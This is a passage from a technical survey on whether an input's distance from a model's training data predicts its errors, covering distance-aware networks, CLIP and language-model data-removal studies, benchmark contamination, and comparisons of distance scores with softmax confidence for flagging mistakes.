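a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ c × ‖x − x′‖

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit stops distinct inputs from collapsing together. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from having drastic effects. In the example with x₂, a lower limit of a = 0.5 would put the test input at least 2.5 away from every training example, and the distance would give a warning.

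One early method, DUQ, adds a penalty during training if the network's output changes too little or too much when the input changes slightly. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced another method, SNGP, which builds limits on this sensitivity into the network's layers. SNGP uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + r(x). If r changes by at most s times the change in x, with s below 1, the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − s and 1 + s. SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

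The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With s = 0.5, ten layers could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its length (0.5¹⁰) or stretch it to about 58 times its length (1.5¹⁰). If the method works in a deep network, it is because the layers don't come close to these extremes.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compares several remedies for feature collapse and finds that two-sided limits reduce it. Most of the benefit came from the residual connections, which many ordinary image networks already have. Requiring the network to be able to reconstruct the input from its features didn't work, and some features still collapsed completely.

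*Density-Softmax* (2023) reports that an upper limit alone considerably improved how well the network's stated probabilities matched its actual accuracy. But an upper limit does nothing to prevent collapse, because a network that maps every input to the same point satisfies any such limit. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* warns that a very tight upper limit makes collapse worse because it squeezes all the features together.

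*Adaptive Catalyst Discovery Using Multicriteria Bayesian Optimization with Representation Learning* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2024) compares the learned features of a network for catalysts with and without SNGP. Without SNGP, structures with unfamiliar chemical compositions were scattered among the training data. Adding it separated most of them, though one group remained close to the training structures. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate or hide gaps, and the paper doesn't compare how well the two sets of features predicted errors.

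Preserving raw distances also preserves irrelevant differences. In the example with 101 variables, a lower limit of 0.5 would force the features of the test input and training example A at least 5 apart, even though their answers are identical. Similarly, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* found that forcing a network trained on plain handwritten digits from MNIST to keep information about colour made it do worse on coloured digits. No setting of the limits can entirely avoid the conflict between keeping essential differences and discarding irrelevant ones, because the training data can't be used to tell whether a variable that never varied is irrelevant, like the colour of a digit, or essential, like x₂.

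### Combining input and feature signals

If raw distance and feature distance miss different errors, using both might catch more. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, tried this on satellite images, using a large pretrained network to map burn scars, floods and landslides. They combined three kinds of warning signal:

- input signals, such as unusual terrain or land cover, or a location with few pretraining images nearby
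- the distance from the image's learned features to the closest of 64 clusters of pretraining features
- the uncertainty and disagreement of several networks trained on the mapping task

A small decision tree used these signals to predict which maps would be poor. The combination did better than any single score on all three tasks, measured by the average error rate at different cut-offs. But Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues removed the signals one kind at a time and found that the input signals contributed nothing. The table gives the AUROC for detecting poor maps.

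| Signals used | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.473 | 0.533 | 0.417 |
| Learned features only | 0.739 | 0.495 | 0.562 |
| All three kinds | 0.791 | 0.725 | 0.654 |
| All except input | 0.840 | 0.739 | 0.661 |

The input signals were no better than guessing at predicting error on their own. The learned features were useful for burn scars, slightly useful for landslides and not useful for floods. Dropping the input signals from the combination raised the AUROC on every task, although the difference was negligible for landslides, which had only 68 test images.

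Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that the input signals add noise when there are few examples to fit the tree. For floods, the tree used the density of pretraining locations in all 30 repeated runs, yet it did slightly better without any input signals. The researchers still keep these signals because they help people understand an alarm. The signals describe terrain and location rather than pixels, so the experiment doesn't test whether raw distance between images would add anything to feature distance.

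## Large pretrained models and the removal of similar training data

Inputs far from the training set may also be rarer, noisier or harder, so a correlation between distance and error doesn't show that distance is the cause. To test this, researchers can remove the training examples closest to the test inputs, retrain the model and see how its accuracy on those inputs changes. Zhu and Liu ran a small version of this test when they removed whole subfamilies of PFAS, but they didn't remove random groups as a control.

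The test matters most for large pretrained models, whose training sets contain hundreds of millions of images or trillions of words from the web. Test examples that differ from an older model's training data may have near-copies in a newer model's training data. High accuracy could then mean either that the newer model performs well on inputs unlike its training data or that its training data contained similar inputs.

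### Similarity and accuracy in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained together so that an image and its caption get similar learned features. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest text. It can do this without training on the labelled categories.

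CLIP recognises drawings far better than older networks. The usual test is ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings of the kinds of object in ImageNet. ImageNet is almost entirely photographs, so networks trained on it have seen few drawings. But the open version of CLIP was trained on LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images from the web, including many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the test drawings have near-copies in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet.

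When test drawings were grouped by similarity to their nearest training image, accuracy rose from 35% at a similarity of 0.38 to 69% near 1. Similarity here is cosine similarity, which is at most 1, in the learned features of a separate CLIP model. The result is only a correlation. A plain drawing of a popular subject probably has close neighbours on the web and is also easy to recognise.

To test for a causal effect, they removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from a deduplicated version of the collection, which held about 200 million, and trained CLIP from scratch each time. They removed either the images most similar to the test set, the least similar ones, or a random selection. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images than when they removed random ones. When they removed the least similar half, accuracy on the drawings rose from 48.6% to 50.2%.

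Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether the training images closest to the ImageNet test sets are simply better training material for any purpose, using two collections of digits, MNIST and SVHN, that look nothing like ImageNet. In several cases, removing the images most similar to the ImageNet test sets raised accuracy on digits, and removing the least similar lowered it. The most similar images therefore helped with the drawings because they resembled the drawings, not because they were better in general.

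### Removing only the closest images

Removing 50 million images takes away much more than near-copies. A narrower experiment asked how well CLIP would do if its training images were no closer to the drawings than ImageNet's are:

1. For each test drawing, find its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the drawing than that.
3. Add ImageNet's training images to what remains, so that each drawing's nearest neighbour is exactly as close as it is in ImageNet.
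4. Train CLIP from scratch on the result.

For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a drawing of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image whose similarity to that drawing is above 0.6 is removed. In total, the procedure removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the training set.

| Training set | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% |
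| The same, without the 8.3 million closest images | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet only (expected) | 68.3% | about 14% |

The 14% figure is an estimate of the accuracy on drawings expected from a network that classifies 68.3% of the photographs correctly. Among networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on drawings rises predictably with accuracy on photographs.

Removing the closest images lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the drawings but barely changed it on the photographs, so the smaller training set is very unlikely to have caused the drop. Closeness to the training data therefore has a causal effect on accuracy. But CLIP's original advantage over the ImageNet networks was about 36 points, and the closest images account for only about 15% of it.

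The same procedure lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, from 72.9% to 69.5%. On four other test sets, accuracy changed by less than 1% in relative terms, but the procedure removed fewer than 400,000 training images for each of these.

### Removing a whole style

For a test drawing of a dog, the 2023 experiment removed the most similar drawings of dogs but left in drawings of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style instead in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024, revised 2025). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train networks to sort images by style. Keeping only the images that the networks classified with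 high confidence gave them one set of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions.

They then trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million images and averaged its accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
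| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Training without renditions roughly halved accuracy on renditions but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The test sets contained some images of the wrong style, and removing them widened the gap on renditions, with 17.8% accuracy for the photographs-only model and 39.6% for the model trained on a random sample. The effect was stable across training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so a moderately larger collection of photographs is unlikely to close the gap.

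The exact size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. A few drawings probably got through the filter, so a perfect filter might have lowered accuracy further. The filter could also have changed which objects appear in the training set. If most images of dragons on the web are drawings, for example, removing drawings also removes most dragons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this, although the steady accuracy on photographs suggests that the model didn't lose much knowledge of ordinary objects.

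The photographs-only model was still right far more often than random guessing among hundreds of classes, so it had learned something that carries over to renditions such as drawings. The more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### Equal nearest-neighbour distance, unequal accuracy

The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different things. The 2023 experiment removed near-copies, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues later estimated that at least 11 million renditions remained afterwards. CLIP could still have learned from these how artists use outlines and flat colour to depict fur or metal, and from photographs what dogs and violins look like. The 2023 study does not establish whether CLIP combines a style and an object in this way.

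The 2023 results also suggest that the distance to one neighbour is a poor summary of a training set. By design, every drawing was equally close to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet and in the reduced LAION set. If this distance determined the error, the two training sets should have produced similar accuracy, but one gave 44.8% and the other would be expected to give about 14%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ImageNet networks also learn from category labels instead of captions, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the training data matter much more than this difference.

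The two training sets do differ in how many images they have slightly farther away than the nearest neighbour. For the drawings, the reduced LAION set had 8.9 million images whose similarity was within 10% of the cutoff, and ImageNet had 131,000. The nearest-neighbour index for environmental maps had the same weakness, because its value did not depend on whether the nearest training site was isolated or part of a dense cluster.

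The researchers measured similarity in the features of one fixed CLIP model, but each retrained network learns its own features. A network trained on millions of drawings may place a drawing of a dog near photographs of dogs, even if the fixed model places them far apart. More varied training data can therefore reduce the error on an input without including any example closer to it in the fixed model's features.

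Both experiments report accuracy over whole test sets. A stricter test of whether distance predicts error on single images would check whether the new mistakes fall mainly on the drawings whose nearest neighbours were removed from the training data.

### Measuring distance from a text corpus

Searching a language model's training data directly for the nearest example is rarely practical. The training text may contain trillions of words, and companies seldom publish it. It is also unclear what counts as one example, since a fact may take up half a sentence in a long document. Researchers therefore use substitutes for distance.

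The simplest check for copied test questions is n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. OpenAI checked GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by looking for runs of 13 words that occurred in both the test questions and the training text. This catches exact copies of longer questions, but a question with fewer than 13 words, such as "What is 24 times 18?", can never match. The check can also miss a reworded copy of a longer question.

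Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. In the corpus of Olmo, a language model with public training data, they found such items for 76% of the problems in a test based on programming contests and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. In controlled experiments, training on such items raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on other questions from the same test. With a realistic share of them in the training data, the gain was 10 to 11 points, though it varied between tests and mostly didn't carry over to related tests.

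Training items with similar learned features but different content gave no such gain. This makes any distance score based on those features ambiguous, because a short distance can mean that a training item poses the same problem as the test item or just covers the same topic, and only items that posed the same problem helped.

Another substitute is frequency, or how often a term or fact occurs in the corpus. It resembles a density score more than a nearest-neighbour distance, because it measures the number of relevant examples rather than how close the nearest one is.

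The third is the likelihood that a language model assigns to the prompt. Such a model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its n tokens:

log p(text) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model assigns to a text can be computed without access to the corpus, but it depends heavily on the text's length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.2 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, even though each token is easier to predict. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens helps, but some unusual texts still get high scores. For example, one word repeated fifty times is very predictable after the first few repetitions, much as an image of a single colour has a high likelihood under an image model.

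*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) compares only statements of similar length and format, and counts those with a low likelihood as rare. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was 21% worse at spotting incorrect statements among the rare ones than among the common ones. This doesn't show that rarity caused the drop, because rare statements may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

### Frequent numbers and arithmetic

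Early evidence on the effect of frequency came from arithmetic, where the same method works for every number. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training corpus is public. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and counted how often each number below 100 occurred in the corpus. They then compared its accuracy on the most frequent tenth of those numbers and on the least frequent tenth.

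With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for frequent numbers than for infrequent ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the infrequent numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. In converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, GPT-J got everything right with 16 worked examples, so there was no gap.

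Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and an obvious alternative explanation is that small and round numbers, which are common in text, are also easier to multiply. Comparing neighbouring numbers helps a little to separate frequency from difficulty. GPT-J did more than 20 points better with 24 than with 23, which is slightly smaller but less common. However, 24 also has more divisors and appears in more familiar products. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because models have become much better at arithmetic since GPT-J.

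### Facts that few documents mention

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) includes a retraining test for facts. For each question in two collections of trivia and search questions, the researchers counted the relevant documents. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 such documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

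BLOOM, the largest model tested, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The number of documents that mentioned only the question's subject, or only its answer, was a weaker predictor of accuracy. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, neither count correlated with accuracy.

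The language models struggled with questions about rare facts because they lacked the information, not because of the questions' wording or complexity. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, perhaps because these ask for simpler facts and come with shorter articles. When Kandpal and colleagues gave the models the right paragraph too, the models' accuracy followed the same pattern.

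To test the causal claim, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages, then chose 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted every document relevant to any of them. This removed about 30% of the corpus. A new model trained on the remaining text did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because even the original model had rarely answered them correctly.

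The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues examined only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the missing documents and the shorter training could both have lowered accuracy on those questions. Comparing them with questions whose documents remained would have separated the two effects. Still, shorter training is unlikely to explain a large drop, and the result fits the evidence from people and from supplied paragraphs.

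Removing the relevant examples should matter more for learning facts than it did for CLIP. A network trained without drawings of violins can still learn about violins from photographs and about drawing from pictures of other subjects, but other poets' birthplaces are little help in working out where Dante was born. How much a model loses therefore depends on whether the missing information can be worked out from the remaining data, which the distance to the nearest example does not measure.

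### Retests on newer models

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts. They extrapolated from a single family of models, and later studies have tested how frequency and model size interact.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) shows that frequency can strongly affect which facts a small model recalls. One model with 209 million parameters recalled 79.9% of the facts that occurred at least 1,024 times and 15.3% of the rest.

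Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references, using an automatic system to check whether the references were real. They found that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of two logarithms:

recall = S(a + b × log N + c × log f)

Here N is the number of parameters, f is how well the training data represent the topic, S is the S-shaped function, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. If the formula holds, doubling N has the same effect as multiplying f by 2^(b/c), so a larger model can make up for a rarer topic.

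Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. The lower figure across families suggests that they also differ in other ways that affect recall, such as the composition of their training data. Recall is strongly related to topic frequency, but the study didn't alter the training data, so it can't establish that frequency is the cause.

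For the most capable models, a fact's rarity seems to affect recall more than storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall that fact directly, without reasoning first. The models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but were much less able to recall the rare facts they had stored. Earlier researchers had usually attributed such failures to limited capacity, but this result suggests that models can also fail to recall facts they have stored.

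The way a question is asked can also change the error, even when the fact and its frequency stay the same. In the same study, models did well on questions that reversed the usual direction of a fact when they could choose from several answers, but struggled when they had to produce the answer. Measures of how often a fact occurs in the corpus can't predict that difference. Rarity still matters, however. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average.

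### Recalling answers and learning skills

Relevant text can help a model in two ways. It may contain the answer, or it may teach a skill that the model can use on new questions. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tried to tell these apart for Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and a public corpus. They matched phrases in each question with phrases of related meaning in its answer, then counted how often the two occurred in the same document. For a question phrase q and an answer phrase r, this gives an estimate of how strongly the corpus links them:

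P(r | q) = documents containing both q and r / occurrences of q

They then computed the rank correlation between these probabilities and the model's own. A high correlation means that the model tends to assign higher probabilities to answers that the corpus links to the question more often.

On trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. For translation and school mathematics, it was not statistically significant. Yet the larger models translated better when the corpus contained more relevant phrase pairs. They also produced more phrase pairs that appeared nowhere in the corpus, which suggests that they had learned to translate from the relevant text instead of copying translations from it. The translation trend is based on only six languages, and the languages with more text may also be easier to translate.

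The evidence on mathematics is weaker because Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the problems, too few to show much about what drives success. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted how closely its reasoning resembled the correct solution instead of how often it was right.

They also changed the distance by rewriting the instructions that precede each question, while leaving the training data unchanged. GPT-4o wrote one version with phrases as common in the corpus as possible and another with phrases as rare as possible. All five models they tested answered more trivia questions correctly with the common phrasing. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, for example, scored 17% with the common phrasing and 9% with the rare. In mathematics, all five did slightly better with the rare phrasing, but the difference was never more than 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to rely on. The trivia result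 is suggestive, since each version was a single prompt and the wording may have differed in clarity as well as frequency.

### Reasoning on unfamiliar combinations

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, might help it solve problems unlike any in its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles so that they would know exactly what the training data contained.

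Each puzzle applies two operations in turn to a short string of letters. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model must write the intermediate string and the final answer. The table shows how often its entire output was correct, and a score for partial overlap with the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match.

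| Test puzzles | Everything correct | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 1.00 |
| Familiar operations in a new combination | 0.01% | 0.69 |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0.45 |
| New operations only | 0% | 0.29 |

Accuracy collapsed at the first step away from the training data, while the partial score fell gradually. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the result had four.

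Strict scoring makes some of these failures look worse than they are. The two operations give the same result in either order. When the models had seen only one order and were tested on the other, they wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but always reached the right answer. In other cases, they wrote correct steps followed by a wrong answer. Whether error rises with distance can therefore depend on whether one scores the reasoning or the answer.

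Zhao and colleagues support their account with a limit on the expected test error:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted chance that the limit fails. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, so it rules out no possible test error. In all three unfamiliar rows of the table, none of the test puzzles could have occurred in training, so Δ is 1. The theorem is therefore consistent with the collapse but doesn't predict it, and it can't distinguish a new combination of familiar operations from an entirely new operation.

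The models quickly began to solve the unfamiliar type of puzzle when further training included it, even at only about 0.015% of the data. Fine-tuned versions of two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar declines on unfamiliar puzzles.

These results come from models trained on very narrow data. Training on only two operations in three combinations does little to make a model learn a general rule for combining operations. Models trained on large parts of the web are exposed to far more combinations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may not capture the variety of natural language and that the training data of commercial models are unknown.

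## Distance compared with the model's own confidence

A distance score requires access to the training data and a search through them. A classifier's confidence takes almost no extra computation, so distance is worth computing only if it reveals mistakes that confidence does not reveal.

### Confidence and ensemble disagreement

A classifier's last layer computes a score zₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

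pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

where K is the number of classes. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84.

A model that predicts a number usually has no such probability. Researchers can instead train an ensemble, which is several models for the same task, and use the standard deviation of their predictions as a warning signal. If three models predict dawn temperatures of 4, 5 and 9 degrees, the standard deviation is 2.6. This signal doesn't always take less computation than distance, because it requires training and running every model.

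### The risk–coverage curve

A system can use a warning signal to refuse the riskiest inputs and pass them to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The table lists ten invented inputs from the most to the least confident prediction. The last column gives the selective risk if the system keeps a row's input and all those above it.

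| Confidence | Distance | Answer | Error rate among inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.20 | right | 0% |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | wrong | 50% |
| 0.97 | 0.30 | right | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | right | 25% |
| 0.93 | 0.50 | right | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | right | 17% |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | right | 14% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | right | 12.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | wrong | 22% |
| 0.52 | 0.15 | wrong | 30% |

Refusing the two least confident inputs lowers the error rate from 30% to 12.5%. Refusing more inputs raises it again, because the mistake made with 98% confidence remains. The area under the curve is the average of the last column, 22.4%. Ranking the inputs by distance instead of confidence gives 28.7%, and a perfect ranking would give 6.5%.

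Distance predicts mistakes less well than confidence in this example, but it still adds information. Refusing every input with a confidence below 0.7 or a distance above 0.8 leaves seven inputs and no mistakes. Keeping the seven inputs with the highest confidence leaves one mistake, and keeping the seven closest to the training data leaves two. Comparing the two rankings therefore can't settle whether distance is useful, and researchers also need to test the two signals together.

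### Errors near a boundary and errors far from the data

Suppose a classifier separates two classes by a single feature x, and the training examples lie between −2 and 2. Its score for class B exceeds its score for class A by 4x, so its predicted probability of class B is 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). At x = 0, on the boundary between the classes, its confidence is 50%. An input there may be very close to training examples of both classes, so its distance from the training data doesn't indicate that the prediction is uncertain.

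At x = 10, the nearest training example is at least 8 away, but the confidence differs from 100% by less than one part in 10¹⁷. The softmax formula makes the classifier more confident as the input moves away from the boundary, even where there are no training examples. The answer may still be right if the pattern continues. If it doesn't, a user can detect the mistake from the distance but not from the confidence.

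An ensemble can help with distant inputs because models that fit the training data equally well may still give different predictions far from it, as King and Zeng's political models did. But sometimes the models all make the same mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ensembles often give more realistic probabilities when the data change moderately, but can still make confident errors when the content changes severely.

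In the program-code experiments of Ievtushenko and colleagues, Qwen was much less accurate on the farthest tenth of the functions than on the nearest tenth, but its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. This alone doesn't show that distance would rank Qwen's errors better than confidence does, since confidence can be too high on every input and still put the inputs in the right order.

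Scores designed to detect images unlike the training data can be worse than the model's own confidence at finding mistakes on familiar images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that tests of such detection reward a score for rating all familiar images as safe, including those the classifier gets wrong.

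One example of the problem is the energy score, which combines the scores of all classes instead of using only the highest probability. In one test, it detected foreign photographs better than confidence did, but was no better at separating them from correctly classified familiar images. It improved detection by rating misclassified familiar images as safer.

Their remedy is to let a second score matter only when it is extremely unusual. If c is the confidence and s is a score computed from the learned features, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on familiar images, the combined score is

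C = −(1 − c) × (1 + exp(−(s − μ + 3σ)/σ))

A lower C means a riskier prediction. For an image with a typical s, the second factor is about 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on confidence. If s is six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is about 21, and an image with 99% confidence gets the same C as a typical image with 80% confidence. Xia and Bouganis report that the combination matched or outperformed confidence alone across a wide range of foreign image collections and convolutional networks.

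### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, propose a distance score that also uses the classifier's answer:

1. In each class, discard a chosen share of the training examples with the fewest others nearby, since these may be outliers.
2. Find the distance from the test input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Find the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
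4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose a network reads a digit as a 4. If the nearest 4 in the training data is at distance 2 and the nearest other digit is at distance 8, the trust score is 8/2 = 4. If the nearest 4 is at distance 6 and the nearest other digit, a 9, is at distance 3, the score is 3/6 = 0.5. A score below 1 is a warning that the network didn't choose the closest class.

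The score also falls for inputs far from all the data. If the nearest 4 is 40 away and the nearest 9 is 44 away, the score is only 1.1. In general, if no two training examples are more than D apart, the score can't exceed 1 + D divided by the distance to the predicted class. A low score can therefore indicate that an input is near a boundary or far from the training set.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small public datasets, using neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It identified both correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the models' own confidence did. But the advantage shrank when they trained a network for longer and its accuracy rose. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the trust score improved little or not at all on confidence, and the CIFAR-100 result was essentially negative. For these image datasets, they measured distance between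 learned features from several layers, and the choice of layer made little difference.

The mathematical guarantee for trust scores covers whether the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, not whether its answer is correct. Where two classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, so an answer can have a high trust score and still be wrong.

### Benchmarks of failure detection

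Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence with a wide range of alternatives on six image collections. They used ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and images of new classes. The only distance score was Mahalanobis distance, measured in the learned features of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, for transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

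| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

For the new classes and house numbers, the benchmark leaves out the network's mistakes on familiar images, so these rows show only how well each score detects foreign images. Distance did better than confidence on two of the three foreign collections. Across all six image collections, it did worse than confidence on every test without new classes. No score in the study outperformed the simple confidence baselines across the full range of tests, but the study didn't include nearest-neighbour distance.

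Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that can make confidence look worse at detecting errors than it is. When a network is extremely confident, the computer may round several different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers but 0.859 with the usual 32-bit ones. A distance score could appear to beat confidence only because of this rounding.

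In a successor to this benchmark, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores, including several newer feature-based ones. They sorted foreign collections into near, middle and far groups by distance from the training images, measured mostly in CLIP's features. The advantage of probability scores for ordinary mistakes, mentioned under density scores, held for both convolutional networks and transformers. On foreign images, the best scores for convolutional networks in the near group were based on the raw class scores, while scores based on the geometry of the learned features became stronger in the middle and far groups. For transformers, the best scores in the middle and far groups mostly measured how poorly the main patterns in the training features could reproduce an image's features.

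They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network from the geometry of its training features alone. This worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another. On transformers and a set of ImageNet models, the recommended scores did about as well as a random selection of the same size.

Other recent work mostly agrees about ordinary mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that in careful evaluations, elaborate scores have rarely detected failures better than simple ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat confidence across all sources of failure. They also cite a benchmark on foreign medical images in which feature-based scores did best.

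### Adding distance to confidence

These benchmarks compare scores one at a time. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether combining scores helps, using a network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It measured the distance from an image's learned features to the average features of its predicted class, with each feature rescaled by its standard deviation. It then used logistic regression to combine this distance with confidence and entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. The table gives the number of mistakes among the images kept. The network made 708 mistakes on the full test set of 10,000 images.

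| Images kept | Confidence | Distance | Confidence, entropy and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 461 | 286 |

The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.923 for confidence, 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for confidence, entropy and distance combined. Confidence and entropy without distance reached 0.924, so adding distance made the ranking worse. A combination can do worse than its best part because logistic regression is fitted to estimate the probability of an error, not to produce the best ranking. Gogulapati's explanation, which the study didn't test, is that the distance term outweighs tiny but useful differences in confidence among the safest images.

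The weaker ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati used separate labelled images to find thresholds that would keep the error rate below 5%, with 95% certainty. With 1,000 labelled images, 84.8% of the test set could be kept using confidence, 80.6% using the three-signal combination and 62.0% using distance. With only 250, 70.8% could be kept using confidence, but none of the thresholds tried for distance or the combination met the guarantee.

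The experiment used a single training run and did not test shifted images, where distance would be most likely to help. Distance to a class average is also a crude measure, and nearest-neighbour distance might have done better.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, found a way to make distance more useful. A ratio of two densities best separates familiar from foreign inputs, and such a ratio also best separates correct from incorrect predictions. For predictions, it is the density of correctly classified inputs divided by that of incorrectly classified ones.

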